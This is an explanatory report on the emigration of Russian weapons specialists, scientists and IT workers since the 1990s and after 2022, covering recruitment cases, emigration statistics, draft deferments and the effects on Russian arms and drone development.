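President Dmitri Medvedev announced in August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the Center, and the government later set the withdrawal for 2015. Officials had long complained about espionage and the Center's tax exemption. They also considered its job done, since most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and state funding had recovered. Russian scientists wanted to keep the Center but, according to WMD Junction, were too weak politically to save it. The Center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

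### The missile engineers bound for North Korea

The best-known attempt to recruit a whole team took place in Miass, a town in the Urals where the Makeyev design bureau had developed the Soviet Union's submarine-launched missiles. In 1992 a man who claimed to have Moscow's authorisation asked local officials whether the bureau's employees would like work abroad. According to a Russian security official cited in The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*, the authorities stopped a group at a Moscow airport that October as they were about to fly to North Korea to modernise its missiles, and Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats.

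Reports differ on who was detained and when. The Independent's *Russia stops scientists' exit* counted 64 detained missile experts. A much later Washington Post investigation, reprinted by IOL, described more than sixty scientists and family members and dated the arrests to the summer of 1993. There may have been more than one attempt to leave, or the later account may have the wrong year. If the total included relatives, the number of engineers was much smaller.

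Russia's intervention may not have kept the designs out of North Korea. The Post obtained documents that Makeyev had shown American business partners in the 1990s, including designs resembling missiles that North Korea later built, but it called the evidence of a transfer partly circumstantial. Analysts generally trace North Korea's Musudan missile to the R-27, a Makeyev design from the 1960s. North Korea tested the Musudan about eight times in 2016, and nearly all the flights failed. It made faster progress in 2017 with a different engine, which some analysts believe smugglers brought from Russia or Ukraine. Shuster (2018) argues in *Did Ukrainian Scientists Arm North Korea's Nuclear Power?* that North Korea could not have launched its warheads without Russian or Ukrainian technology. American intelligence officials thought North Korea could build such engines itself, and Ukraine denied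 supplying them.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko in Iran

Vyacheslav Danilenko spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two centres for designing nuclear warheads. He worked on explosions there and helped discover that they can produce tiny diamonds. After the Soviet collapse he tried to make a business of these "nanodiamonds", which are useful in polishes and lubricants, and offered his services to Iran.

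In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, published a report on possible military work in Iran. It said that a foreign expert had been in the country from about 1996 to about 2002, officially to help make nanodiamonds, and had also lectured on the physics of explosions. The Agency had confirmed his stay in three ways, including by interviewing him. It reported strong indications that his work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosive at many points almost simultaneously, and high-speed equipment for checking that the system worked. A bomb that squeezes its core inwards needs both. The report stated that Iran had tested such a system on a hemispherical shell of explosive in 2003, after the expert had left.

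The Agency did not name him, but the Washington Post and a Washington research institute soon identified him as Danilenko. He told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was neither a nuclear physicist nor the founder of Iran's nuclear programme. The Post reported that he had acknowledged his work in Iran to the inspectors but said he had believed it was for civilian engineering.

Danilenko's answer does not contradict the IAEA's account. He could have taught his hosts about diamonds while they learned about detonators, because making both depends on controlling and measuring shock waves. The evidence does not show that he knew they were doing so. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's weapons-related work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills.

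### What a few specialists can pass on

Other reports of recruitment are less well documented. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks arms proliferation, lists a 1993 press claim that China had recruited as many as a thousand Russian weapons specialists. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 when he was desperate for work, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons agency had emigrated, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) describes Iranian recruiters visiting former biological weapons institutes near Moscow. Two people there knew of about six colleagues who had travelled to Iran. The institutes'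 leaders acknowledged the visits but said they had no interest in helping anyone develop biological weapons.

A specialist's most valuable contribution is often knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which approaches failed, how to measure a result and what a good test looks like. Danilenko could save Iranian engineers years of trial and error on one component, but he could not give them the enriched uranium, factory or many other specialists that a warhead requires. The Musudan failures suggest that even a proven design is not enough without the engineers who built it, their materials and their test records.

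A specialist's knowledge is much more useful to a state that already has the other expertise and industry a weapons program needs. When Klaus Fuchs passed on details of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union had its own physicists and a government willing to commit whatever resources the reactors required. It tested a close copy in August 1949. Specialists can also spread their knowledge without emigrating, by teaching foreign students. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the main danger had shifted from Russian experts moving abroad to foreigners learning about missiles and other weapons at post-Soviet institutes. Russia had closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in July 1998, but border checks could not have stopped the students from taking home what they had already learned.

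## Russia since 2022: who left, why, and who came back

In the 1990s, Russian scientists who gave up research usually took another job in the same city. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many skilled Russians left the country instead. Social Foresight Group's *Новые российские диаспоры в Армении, Израиле, Казахстане, Сербии и Турции* (2023), a study of the new Russian communities abroad, cites an estimate of 850,000 to 900,000 emigrants. Mironenko's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* gives a cautious figure of 650,000 people who had left and not returned by July 2024. The second figure is lower partly because it leaves out people who came back. Neither figure counts engineers separately.

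### Three waves

The first wave left in the weeks after the invasion. Most of its IT workers went to countries that admit Russians without a visa, such as Armenia, Georgia, Turkey, Serbia and Kazakhstan. The second followed President Putin's announcement in September 2022 of a "partial mobilisation" of 300,000 troops. According to The Bell's *Russia's IT exodus and the Kremlin's futile efforts to reverse it*, men and women left the IT industry in about equal numbers in the spring, but twice as many men as women left in the autumn.

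A smaller third wave began in the summer of 2026. Ukrainian officials said Russia would order another mobilisation after its September parliamentary election, but the Kremlin denied this. Ukrainian drone attacks had also caused fuel shortages, and the Russian government cited the attacks to justify harsh limits on internet access. ABC News' *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a group that helps Russians abroad, which received nearly eight times as many queries in August as in May. The reporters found no queues at the border and described the exodus as far smaller than in 2022.

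Border statistics seem to contradict this, but the record number of Russian trips to Georgia in 2026 is compatible with ordinary growth in travel. The Moscow Times' *Рекордное за 17 лет число россиян выехало в Грузию, Армению и Сербию* (2026) reports that Russians made 660,300 trips to Georgia between July and September 2026, 43% more than in the same months of 2022. However, the mobilisation began only in the last ten days of that 2022 quarter, and most people who cross a border go home again. The 2026 figure was 7% higher than in 2025, while tourist trips abroad rose by 13.7% to 11.42 million over the first nine months of 2026, according to Interfax's *Россияне в 2026 году выезжали за границу с туристическими целями* (2026). Trips to Armenia rose faster, by 17%, so that total may include some draft-related departures.

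### The ministry's 100,000

In December 2022 Russia's digital ministry announced that about 10% of the country's IT workers, more than 100,000 people, had left that year and not returned. A source close to the ministry told The Bell that 35,000 had gone in the spring and another 70,000 to 80,000 after the mobilisation. The ministry later said that 66,000 came back in 2023.

IT workers themselves give much higher figures. Balabanova and Lazenkova (2026), in *Внешняя миграция российских IT-специалистов* ("The external migration of Russian IT specialists"), surveyed IT workers for HSE University in Moscow. On average, respondents who had stayed in Russia said that 25% of the IT people they knew had left, while those who had left said 46%. People who emigrate tend to have friends who emigrate, so neither average is a good estimate for the industry.

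### Counting departures on GitHub

Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, used GitHub profiles rather than ministry figures or surveys to estimate departures. He drew on an existing census of developers who had contributed code to public projects at least 100 times in 2019–20. The census recorded where they lived in February 2021, a year before the invasion. Wachs took the roughly 45,000 whose profiles gave a location in Russia or nearby countries and checked those profiles again on 22 June and 8 November 2022.

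Some of the 15,543 developers whom the census had placed in Russia now listed another country. Others had deleted their profile, removed their location, or replaced it with something uninformative like "the moon". People do these things in peacetime too, so Wachs compared Russia with ten eastern European countries, including Estonia and Serbia.

| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Ten comparison countries | Difference (percentage points) |
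|---|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% | 8.3 |
| No usable location | 13.2% | 2.4% | 10.8 |
| Deleted | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Any of the three | 27.8% | 7.8% | 20.0 |

Subtracting the comparison rate from the Russian one gives the excess departures, meaning those beyond what normal mobility would produce. A low estimate counts only people who listed a new country, and a high estimate assumes that everyone who hid or deleted their location had left too:

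$$D_{low} = 11.1 - 2.8 = 8.3 \qquad D_{high} = 27.8 - 7.8 = 20.0$$

The share of Russia's active open-source developers who had left was roughly 8 to 20 percentage points above the normal rate, or about 1,300 to 3,100 extra departures among 15,543 developers. The range is wide almost entirely because some developers hid their location. Wachs could not tell which of them had left Russia. Some had probably left without settling elsewhere, while others may have stayed and hidden their location because they thought a Russian address was bad for business.

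Neither end of the range is a strict limit. GitHub doesn't check locations, so a freelancer in Moscow who fears losing foreign clients can list Berlin, and enough such cases would put the true figure below 8. The estimate would also be too high if people in the comparison countries became more reluctant to move after the invasion, or if many of the Russians had left in 2021, before the war. Anyone who moved to Tbilisi without updating their profile still counts as living in Russia, which pushes the estimate down.

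The sample matters as well. Programmers who publish open-source code can often work from anywhere, and many have contacts abroad, so they are probably more mobile than the person who maintains a regional bank's payroll system. Like publication data, GitHub also leaves out most people who write guidance software in a closed design bureau. The ministry's 10% falls inside Wachs's range, which makes it more believable, but the two figures describe different groups. (The Bell's summary of the study says that 13.2% of Russian developers had changed country. That is the share with no usable location, and the correct figure is 11.1%.)

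Wachs's two snapshots also place the departures earlier than the ministry did. By 22 June the share listing a new country was already 5.1 points above the comparison group, more than half of the November excess, whereas The Bell's source put about two thirds of the departures after the mobilisation. Wachs took the second snapshot less than two months after the mobilisation began, when many people who had fled to Kazakhstan had probably not yet updated their profiles, so the study likely misses a good part of the second wave.

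### The people who left were more senior

Developers who listed a new country had made an average of 418 code contributions in 2019–20, compared with 301 for those who still listed Russia. The medians were closer, at 204 and 171. Those who left were 11.1% of the developers but had made 14.0% of the contributions.

The developers who left were also better connected. Wachs linked any two Russian developers who had worked on the same project, and found that leavers had an average of 3.6 collaborators and stayers 1.4. Removing the leavers broke this network into separate pieces much more than removing the same number of developers at random, which he tried 1,000 times. The leavers had also accounted for about a fifth of Russian developers' collaborations with people in other countries.

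Part of this gap may come from the method. Someone who uses GitHub every day is more likely to update their location after moving, so the confirmed leavers probably include too many active developers, while some less active developers who left are counted as having stayed. The HSE survey supports the finding with different evidence. Among respondents with an employer, 57% of those who had left were senior developers, compared with 29% of those who stayed, and 3% were juniors, compared with 13%. The survey sample has its own problems, but it would be odd for both methods to produce the same pattern by mistake.

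Wachs estimated that developers arriving from Russia and Belarus raised the number of active GitHub developers by 94% in Georgia and 42% in Armenia. Georgia had only 180 such developers before, so its increase was about 169 people. The United States took the largest share of the Russians who moved, 12%, and Germany took 9%. People also tended to follow their contacts, with 11.5% moving to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with 0.4% when Wachs shuffled the destinations at random.

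Some people who moved abroad kept working for Russian employers. In the HSE survey, 34% of those who had left kept their old job remotely, and 30% were working for Russian companies in early 2024. A Russian bank whose programmer moves to Belgrade may lose very little, at least until the programmer finds a better job. The survey also found that 27% of those who left had worked for foreign companies before they moved, so in their case Russia lost taxpayers more than Russian firms lost expertise.

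Host countries may not make full use of these emigrants' skills either. About 15% of those who had left said their work had become less complex over the previous two years, compared with 5% of those who stayed. One project manager in Israel told the researchers that his new job was similar to one he had held 13 years earlier.

### Scientists

Scientists have left more slowly than programmers. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) found that Russia lost about 0.8% of its active researchers a year, net, from 2022 to 2024, whereas arrivals and departures had roughly balanced before the war. The study used the publication database Scopus and assigned each researcher to the country that appeared most often in their addresses. Physics and astronomy, computer science and mathematics lost the most, and dentistry and the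 health professions lost less. Most emigrants went to established destinations such as Germany, the United States and Switzerland. Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan became more important, but China and India saw no significant increase, even though neither joined the Western sanctions.

A rate of 0.8% a year is about 2.4% over three years, well below Wachs's 8 percentage points in less than two years. The figures are not quite comparable, because Lovakov subtracts people who came to Russia, while Wachs counts only people who left. Moves also show up late in Lovakov's count, as they do in other counts based on addresses.

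The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences has said that scholars who left in 2022 are returning in large numbers and that the danger of a brain drain has passed. Goble (2025), in *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years*, contrasts this claim with a study from HSE, where Lovakov works, that found the same annual loss of 0.8%. The study found that departures have slowed considerably since 2022 but have not reversed. Some scholars may have come back, but a net rate already includes returnees, so if enough had returned to end the brain drain, the net loss should have disappeared by 2024. It had not, although recent returnees may take time to show up in the data.

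Estimates of absolute numbers are less reliable. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) put the loss at up to 2,500 scientists, using records from ORCID, an international register of researchers. The newspaper's earlier count, which compared staff lists on university websites before and after the invasion, found only 270. Comparing staff lists would miss anyone who kept a Russian post while working abroad, and the ORCID count has the usual weaknesses of address records.

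### Why they left

Russians had at least four kinds of reason to leave, and each suggests something different about military work:

- **Moral objection.** An engineer who thinks the war is wrong would probably have refused to build weapons at home, and might agree to help Ukraine from abroad.
- **Fear of the draft.** This engineer may stay if the state exempts him. Since defence jobs often carry a draft deferment, the same fear can push him into an arms factory.
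- **Repression.** Someone who fears prosecution is unlikely to come back while the same government is in power.
- **Working conditions.** If the problem was blocked software or a dead bank card, an end to sanctions could solve it.

The largest body of evidence is OutRush, a survey that follows Russian emigrants over time. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Do Incentives Matter When Politics Drive Emigration?* (2026), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Emil Kamalov, about 21,000 people who had left since the invasion took part over five survey waves. About 41% worked in IT, and roughly 80% gave political reasons for leaving. Meduza's *Less sadness, more frustration* (2025) reports that 80% of the IT workers in the 2024 wave cited disagreement with the government and 37% cited the risk of being drafted.

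The HSE survey gave similar results. Among those who had left, 82% said they had not felt safe in Russia, 79% cited political disagreement with what was happening there, and 49% cited worse working conditions, such as blocked websites, software and bank cards. Only 14% had left for an attractive job offer, and 21% had moved because their employer did.

These answers overlap too much to divide the emigrants into four groups. If 82% chose safety and 79% chose politics, at least 61% chose both. "Safety" can mean safety from the draft, the police or drone strikes. "Political disagreement" can mean believing the invasion is a crime or being angry about censorship. The HSE list also has no item for refusing to work on weapons, and 97% of the respondents who had an employer worked for private companies. HSE, a Russian university, could hardly have offered "opposition to the invasion" as an answer,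 since Russian law punishes "discrediting" the army.

Individual accounts are just as mixed. In Meduza's *Rumors of another mobilization have pushed some Russians from contingency plans* (2026), Alexey, a reader from the Moscow region, said he was leaving because "I don't want to take part in war crimes". He also feared the draft, which would have forced him to take part, and he had wanted to move to the Czech Republic even before the war. Another reader, a Moscow medical worker who would be liable for military service, said the last straw was an advertisement for Alabuga Polytechnic, a college attached to an industrial zone that builds attack drones.

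The proportion of men among those leaving Russia jumped after the mobilisation, which suggests that the draft was a motive. This does not mean that the second wave supported the war, since researchers have found that it held much the same attitudes as the first, according to Russia.Post. Belarus did not mobilise its citizens, but 16.8% of its developers had listed a new country by November 2022, a larger share than in Russia. The crackdown on protests there in 2020 and 2021 and the fear of being drawn into the war were apparently enough to make people leave, though the figure includes people who left before the invasion.

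Scientists seem to have had more reason to fear the police. Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers* reports a survey in which scientists most often named a "difficult psychological situation" as a reason to leave, followed by the threat of political persecution. Novaya Gazeta Europe points to treason cases against Russian physicists and government attempts to monitor scientists' foreign contacts, both of which could reasonably worry a physicist with foreign co-authors.

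### How far these surveys can be trusted

There is no list of Russian emigrants to sample at random, so researchers rely on volunteers. OutRush's 2024 survey round had 8,590 respondents: 2,290 from earlier rounds, 2,758 reached through social media ads, 1,026 reached through links in news outlets, 420 invited by other respondents, and 2,096 who had emigrated between 2014 and 2021. Balabanova and Lazenkova recruited 316 respondents, about 170 of them living abroad, from three Telegram groups for IT workers. They also interviewed 21 people.

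People who follow independent Russian media in exile, or join groups about relocation, are likely to be more political and more settled abroad than the average emigrant. The OutRush team believes its advertisements reduced this bias but could not remove it. Respondents also describe their motives after the fact, and may prefer to say that they objected to the war than that they panicked, because it sounds more dignified.

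The survey samples may contain far too many IT workers. If 41% of all emigrants worked in IT, even the cautious total of 650,000 would include about 270,000 IT workers, but the ministry counted 100,000. Part of the gap exists because the total includes children and others who do not work, and the ministry may also have counted too few. But IT workers probably answer online surveys more readily than other emigrants. The 80% figure for political reasons is therefore best read as describing the respondents, not all emigrants. Comparisons within a sample, such as between seniors and juniors or between scenarios, are somewhat safer.

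### Visas and residence permits

Many people who wanted to leave could not go where they wanted. Alexey had a friend in the Czech Republic who would have hired him, but the country stopped issuing work visas to Russians after the invasion. He sold an inherited flat and chose Paraguay. In the HSE survey, the most common reason for choosing a country, mentioned by 49%, was that it did not require a visa. Among IT workers who had stayed in Russia, 33% named difficulties with visas and other documents as an obstacle to leaving, and about as many said they lacked the money.

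Russians have often found it hard to stay in the countries that were easy to enter. In the 2024 OutRush wave, 54% of emigrants were worried about their legal status, as were 80% of those in Turkey and Georgia. According to Mironenko, 58% of the Russians who had settled in Georgia and 47% of those in Turkey and Armenia had moved on, compared with about 1% of those in Germany, Spain, the Netherlands or the United States. Serbia, which has a simple immigration system, was the most popular second destination. Georgia also expels some Russians, but the 109 it expelled in the third quarter of 2026 (Герцен, 2026, *Грузия за третий квартал 2026 года выдворила 109 граждан России*) are very few compared with the 660,300 trips.

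Legal limits on work can also be a problem for émigrés. According to Russia.Post, European authorities have listed services that companies may not provide to Russian citizens, as well as Russian firms that residents may not work for. These rules hurt the Russian employers they target, but they also make life harder for émigré programmers who still depend on a Moscow salary, and may lead some of them to return.

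*On the Move*, the OutRush team's report on the 2024 wave, calls for simpler legal procedures so that host countries can use the emigrants' skills. This also seems right for countries that want to weaken Russia's economy, because a visa refusal can keep a senior engineer working in Russia.

### Who came back

Estimates of the share of emigrants who have returned range from 8% to about two thirds, but they cover different groups and periods. The ministry's figure of 66,000 out of 100,000 covers IT workers who left in 2022. Finion, a Moscow relocation firm, estimated that up to 45% of everyone who left that year had returned, though a relocation firm knows most about its own clients. RANEPA, a Russian state academy, found that 10% of those who had left since the invasion were living in Russia again. An OutRush survey found that over 15% had returned, including people who had gone back only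 temporarily (The Moscow Times, *15% of Russians Who Fled War, Mobilization Have Returned*, 2023). OutRush's later figure of 8% covers only the year from summer 2023 to summer 2024.

If emigrants kept returning at 8% a year, 22% of a group would be back after three years. The RANEPA result suggests a smaller total, and a state academy has little reason to play down returns. In the HSE survey, about 13% of the IT workers who had left were back in Russia, though the survey probably missed some returnees, who have less reason to stay in groups about relocation. The ministry's figure of two thirds is hard to reconcile with these figures. It may include people who came back briefly to sell a flat or see their parents, as nearly one in four emigrants in the OutRush survey did in 2024.

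Those who returned had often struggled abroad. In the OutRush survey, 34% of returnees had not found a good job, 34% missed home and 32% disliked the country they had moved to. 10% of returnees could afford a car, compared with 18% of those still abroad. This suggests that less successful emigrants have been more likely to return than the senior developers whom foreign companies were glad to hire. Some returnees have left again. A marketer who told the Associated Press about leaving for Georgia in August 2026 had first fled in 2022.

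The Russian government has tried to speed up returns with subsidised mortgages for IT workers and exemptions from mobilisation for people in critical professions. In 2023 parliament also debated free flights home and higher taxes for those who stayed abroad. Kamalov and Sergeeva (2024) argue that the Kremlin needs only certain individuals back, not the whole diaspora. This is plausible for weapons programmes.

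OutRush tested what might work by asking emigrants whether they would return under different political conditions:

| Hypothetical change in Russia | Share who would return |
|---|---|
| War continues, with a draft exemption for the family | No increase |
| War ends, same government | About 5% |
| War ends, with an amnesty but the same government | About 15% |
| Pro-democratic forces take power | About 40% |

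IT workers, scientists, teachers and journalists were about equally unlikely to return unless Russia democratised. A good job or a path to citizenship abroad made people less willing to go back, and democratic decline in the host country made them more willing.

The zero for draft exemptions needs careful interpretation. Stanford CDDRL's *Migration, Integration, and Activism Among Russian Emigrants* lists conscription among the main reasons that emigrants stay away. In the HSE survey, 17% of the IT workers abroad said that guarantees of safety or a military exemption could influence their decision, which is weaker than saying they would return. The difference may arise because an exemption solves only one of their problems, or because they don't trust the government to keep its promise after it announced a mobilisation that few of them expected.

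These answers are about hypothetical events. Some emigrants who say they would return to a democratic Russia will have a mortgage and children at school in places like Belgrade before that becomes possible. Russia.Post argues that the chance of return falls close to zero after two years abroad, and everyone in the first two waves left more than two years ago.

Exemptions may do more to stop people leaving. Among the IT workers who had never left, 36% named a deferment or exemption from military service as a reason to stay, compared with 72% who named their family and 25% who called themselves patriots.

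## Russia since 2022: what happened to its weapons and AI work

Some IT workers stay in Russia because young men can defer conscription, the year of compulsory military service, for as long as they work in the industry. Reservists need a separate exemption to avoid mobilisations like the one of September 2022.

### How the draft deferment works

President Putin created the deferment by decree in March 2022. According to The Insider, it first covered men under 27. Russia then raised the upper age of conscription to 30 from January 2024, and the digital ministry planned to raise the deferment's limit to match, as reported in Interfax's *Russian IT specialists to be deferred from army until aged 30*. Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development's *The acceptance of applications for deferred service of IT specialists* (2024) sets out the conditions for that year's autumn draft:

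1. The applicant is a male Russian citizen aged 18 to 30.
2. He has a degree in a subject on a government list. The 2022 list had more than 60 entries, including mathematics, radio engineering, robotics, aircraft engineering and shipbuilding, so it covers people who could design missiles as well as people who write banking apps.
3. He works normal hours, under an employment contract, for an IT company that the digital ministry has accredited. Freelancers do not qualify.
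4. He has worked for accredited companies for at least 11 of the 12 months before the draft begins. The ministry waives this rule for people who found their job within a year of graduating.

The worker could apply online, or his company could put him on its list. The company had to confirm his details by 11 August, the digital ministry passed the names to the Defence Ministry by the end of August, and draft boards decided between October and December. He had to qualify again for the next draft.

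If he loses his job, his employer must tell the local military office within five working days or pay a fine of up to 5,000 roubles (about $65), according to the consultancy Acsour. He can change employers, because months at any accredited company count towards the 11 he needs. Suppose he leaves one accredited company at the end of March and the draft starts on 1 October. He has his 11 months if he starts at another on 1 May, but only ten if he starts on 1 June, and then the army can take him that autumn. So he can refuse a particular employer's military work if another accredited company hires him within about a month.

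It has become harder for IT workers to avoid the draft while between jobs. Since 2026 draft boards have worked all year round, though the army still sends conscripts to their units in two periods (Галустян, 2026, *С 1 октября стартует осенний призыв*). A general quoted in *Более 350 тыс. россиян получили отсрочку от призыва без визита в военкомат* (Алешин, 2026) said that the military register now updates IT workers' deferments automatically, using data from employers and state bodies.

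Health exemptions from conscription have also become harder to get. *Exemptions and deferrals*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites an estimate that 30–40% of conscripts seek one. In September 2025 the authorities stopped treating several conditions as disqualifying, including well-controlled asthma and mild high blood pressure. A young man with well-controlled asthma therefore has more reason than before to take a job at an accredited company.

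### Accreditation, taxes and mortgages

A worker can lose his draft deferment if his employer does not renew its accreditation. In June 2026, three weeks before the deadline, more than 16,000 IT companies had applied for renewal and about 3,000 had not. The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reported in *Власти предупреждают* ("The authorities warn") that men under 30 at companies that lost accreditation could face the draft, their colleagues would lose subsidised mortgages, and the companies would lose their tax breaks.

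Accreditation also gives the government power over the companies. New rules bar foreign-controlled companies from accreditation, according to a tax bulletin from the Russian consultancy Delret. In April 2026 Delret's legal digest reported that IT companies could lose accreditation for letting through traffic from VPNs, which Russians use to reach blocked websites. A programmer's protection from the draft could then depend on whether his employer blocks customers who use VPNs.

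Accredited companies pay social insurance contributions at reduced rates of 15% on salaries up to a threshold and 7.6% above it. Business Magazine's *Government expands tax benefits access for state-owned IT companies* (2026) reports that the government has extended these rates to companies that are at least half state-owned.

Their employees can also get a mortgage at no more than 6% interest. By July 2026, 100,000 people had done so, according to CNews. In 2024 the government shifted the scheme towards keeping staff in the regions, and nearly 22,000 have borrowed on the new terms. Many of the borrowers would probably have stayed in Russia without the loans, because people who plan to emigrate rarely buy a flat.

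### When the state broke its promise

Timur Izmailov, an IT specialist at Raiffeisen Bank, worked with Russia's Mir payment system. At 33 he was too old for conscription, but the army called him up as a reservist on 23 September 2022. The same day, the Defence Ministry announced that it would not mobilise employees in IT, communications, media and banking. Meduza (2022) reported that the army sent him into combat on 7 October and that mortar fire killed him six days later.

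Izmailov's lawyer filed more than seven complaints and a lawsuit. He said that the central bank had sent the General Staff a list of exempt employees on 28 September, but that the local military office had never received it. The online form for mobilisation exemptions opened only on 27 September, when Izmailov had been in the army for four days. Each application also needed the electronic signature of the company's director, according to instructions reproduced by the accounting site Buhgalteria.ru. His case helps to explain why emigrants surveyed by OutRush gave so little weight to promises of exemption.

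The Defence Ministry also recruits IT workers, whom the digital ministry shields. In October 2026 advertisements on a website for freelancers sought "IT specialists" and software developers to join Rubicon, an elite drone unit. They offered a one-off payment of up to 2 million roubles, at least 300,000 roubles a month, debt relief and a plot of land. The Moscow Times' *Россиян начали заманивать на войну под предлогом работы IT-специалистами* (2026) reported that a journalist who asked about safety received an automatic reply that remote work was impossible. Applicants needed only to be 18 to 35 and confident with a computer, so the recruiters were probably looking for soldiers more than engineers. The army needed soldiers because 234,000 people signed contracts between January and August 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier.

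### Treason trials of hypersonics researchers

Between June 2022 and April 2023 Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. In 2024 courts convicted two of them of treason, sentencing Anatoly Maslov, aged 77, to 14 years and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Shiplyuk said the information he had allegedly passed on at a conference in China was freely available online.

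In an open letter in May 2023, their colleagues wrote that the institute had checked the three men's papers and talks for secrets. They said they no longer knew how to do their jobs safely and that the best young employees were leaving science. Such trials discourage researchers from having foreign contacts, which makes emigration harder. They also damage one of the few fields in which Russia has taken real technical risks. The FSB arrested all three men while they were still working in Russia, so the state itself caused this loss of expertise.

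### The shortage of factory workers

The Russian defence industry is short of qualified workers. Boulègue (2025), in *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, cites official estimates of the shortfall from 140,000 to 400,000. The higher figure is about a fifth of the industry's workforce, which implies a total of roughly 2 million workers, so the lower figure is about 7%. The estimates come from different years, so the shortage may have shrunk or officials may have changed what they count.

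Emigration explains little of the worker shortage. The lower estimate includes about 50,000 highly skilled workers, so most of the shortage is in other jobs, such as running machine tools and assembling vehicles, which emigrant web developers would not have been doing. The army has taken far more of these workers, by recruiting them directly and by competing with employers for the same men. In eight months of 2026, 234,000 people signed army contracts, more than the lower estimate of the entire shortage. Boulègue also blames low pay, poor conditions, corruption, and competition from other industries and between arms companies.

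The state has filled some jobs with students. An official said in 2024 that more than 90,000 college students were working at defence companies. Training a missile designer takes much longer than training a machinist. Factories have also cut paid holidays, lengthened shifts and introduced six-day weeks, though many cannot pay for the extra shifts or find qualified people to work them.

### The loss of designers and researchers

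The loss of software and research staff is more clearly linked to emigration. Boulègue describes "innovation stagnation", in which companies add new components to Soviet-era designs instead of developing new systems. He says a main cause is that scientists and young engineers are in short supply and continue to leave.

His figures for these losses are old. The estimate of 70,000 departed IT specialists comes from a June 2022 report and closely matches an industry association's estimate for February and March of that year alone, so it omits everyone who fled the mobilisation. The average age of over 70 in design bureaus and research centres comes from a 2018 paper. An average that high is hard to believe for whole institutions, but if it is even roughly right, the bureaus had failed to recruit a generation of engineers well before the invasion.

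Other causes also predate 2022. Russia has fallen in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking, since 2017, and was 59th of 133 countries in 2024. The government set up the Foundation for Advanced Research in 2012 to turn ideas into weapons. It started with about $70 million a year for 40 to 50 projects, or around $1.5 million each. Secrecy and mutual distrust keep civilian researchers away from the arms industry. Young engineers had long preferred private companies, so many of those who left after 2022 would probably never have worked on weapons.

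Boulègue also observes that Russian research institutes have little trouble producing ideas and blueprints, but that the industry struggles to turn them into systems. This suggests that machine tools, imported components and money are scarcer than inventors. His paper cannot measure how much each of these matters. Waldinger could compare German departments that lost scientists after 1933 with those that did not, but in Russia, sanctions, war orders and emigration hit the whole industry at once, and design bureaus do not publish their staff lists.

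Russia's weakened arms industry can still produce many weapons. Boulègue expects it to keep building ones that are "good enough" to threaten Ukraine and NATO, while falling further behind the West and China. The loss of young designers would matter most in ten or twenty years, when Russia needs to replace its Soviet designs.

### Volunteers instead of design bureaus

Drones are the main exception to the stagnation. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and examinations of captured drones. The Ukrainian evidence comes from one side of the war, though captured hardware is hard to misrepresent.

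The Molniya is a small attack aircraft made of foam and plywood, which civilian engineers and volunteers designed in garages. The government paid for mass production only after the aircraft had worked at the front. The first versions cost about $300, and versions with better cameras and a satellite link cost around $5,000. The better-known Lancet drone costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets.

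The Molniya drone needs only simple AI. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and software tracks that patch of the image as it moves. If Ukrainian jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds, the drone keeps steering towards the patch. The software does not have to distinguish a tank from a truck, so a few hobbyists can do work that would once have gone to a design bureau.

Probably few of the volunteers who build attack drones in their evenings have left Russia. They support the war, while most of the people who emigrated opposed it or wanted to avoid fighting in it.

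Evidence from the established companies is mixed. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, seems to use the same image-recognition software in its military drones as in its civilian ones, which inspect pipelines and look for fires, so its civilian customers pay for programmers and supply data that help improve the weapons. Kronshtadt, which depends on state contracts, promised swarms of cooperating drones but has never verifiably fielded one, and by August 2025 it was close to bankruptcy. CSIS attributes Kronshtadt's failure to sanctions, debt, slow development and overpromising, and does not mention staff losses.

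### The V2U and public software

The V2U is a Russian drone that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive for about 40 to 60 kilometres. Versions that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained a modem for the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so no operator could have controlled them in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

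CSIS's evidence that V2U drones find and attack targets in groups is weaker. In May 2025 seven of them reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But drones intercepted the following month still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

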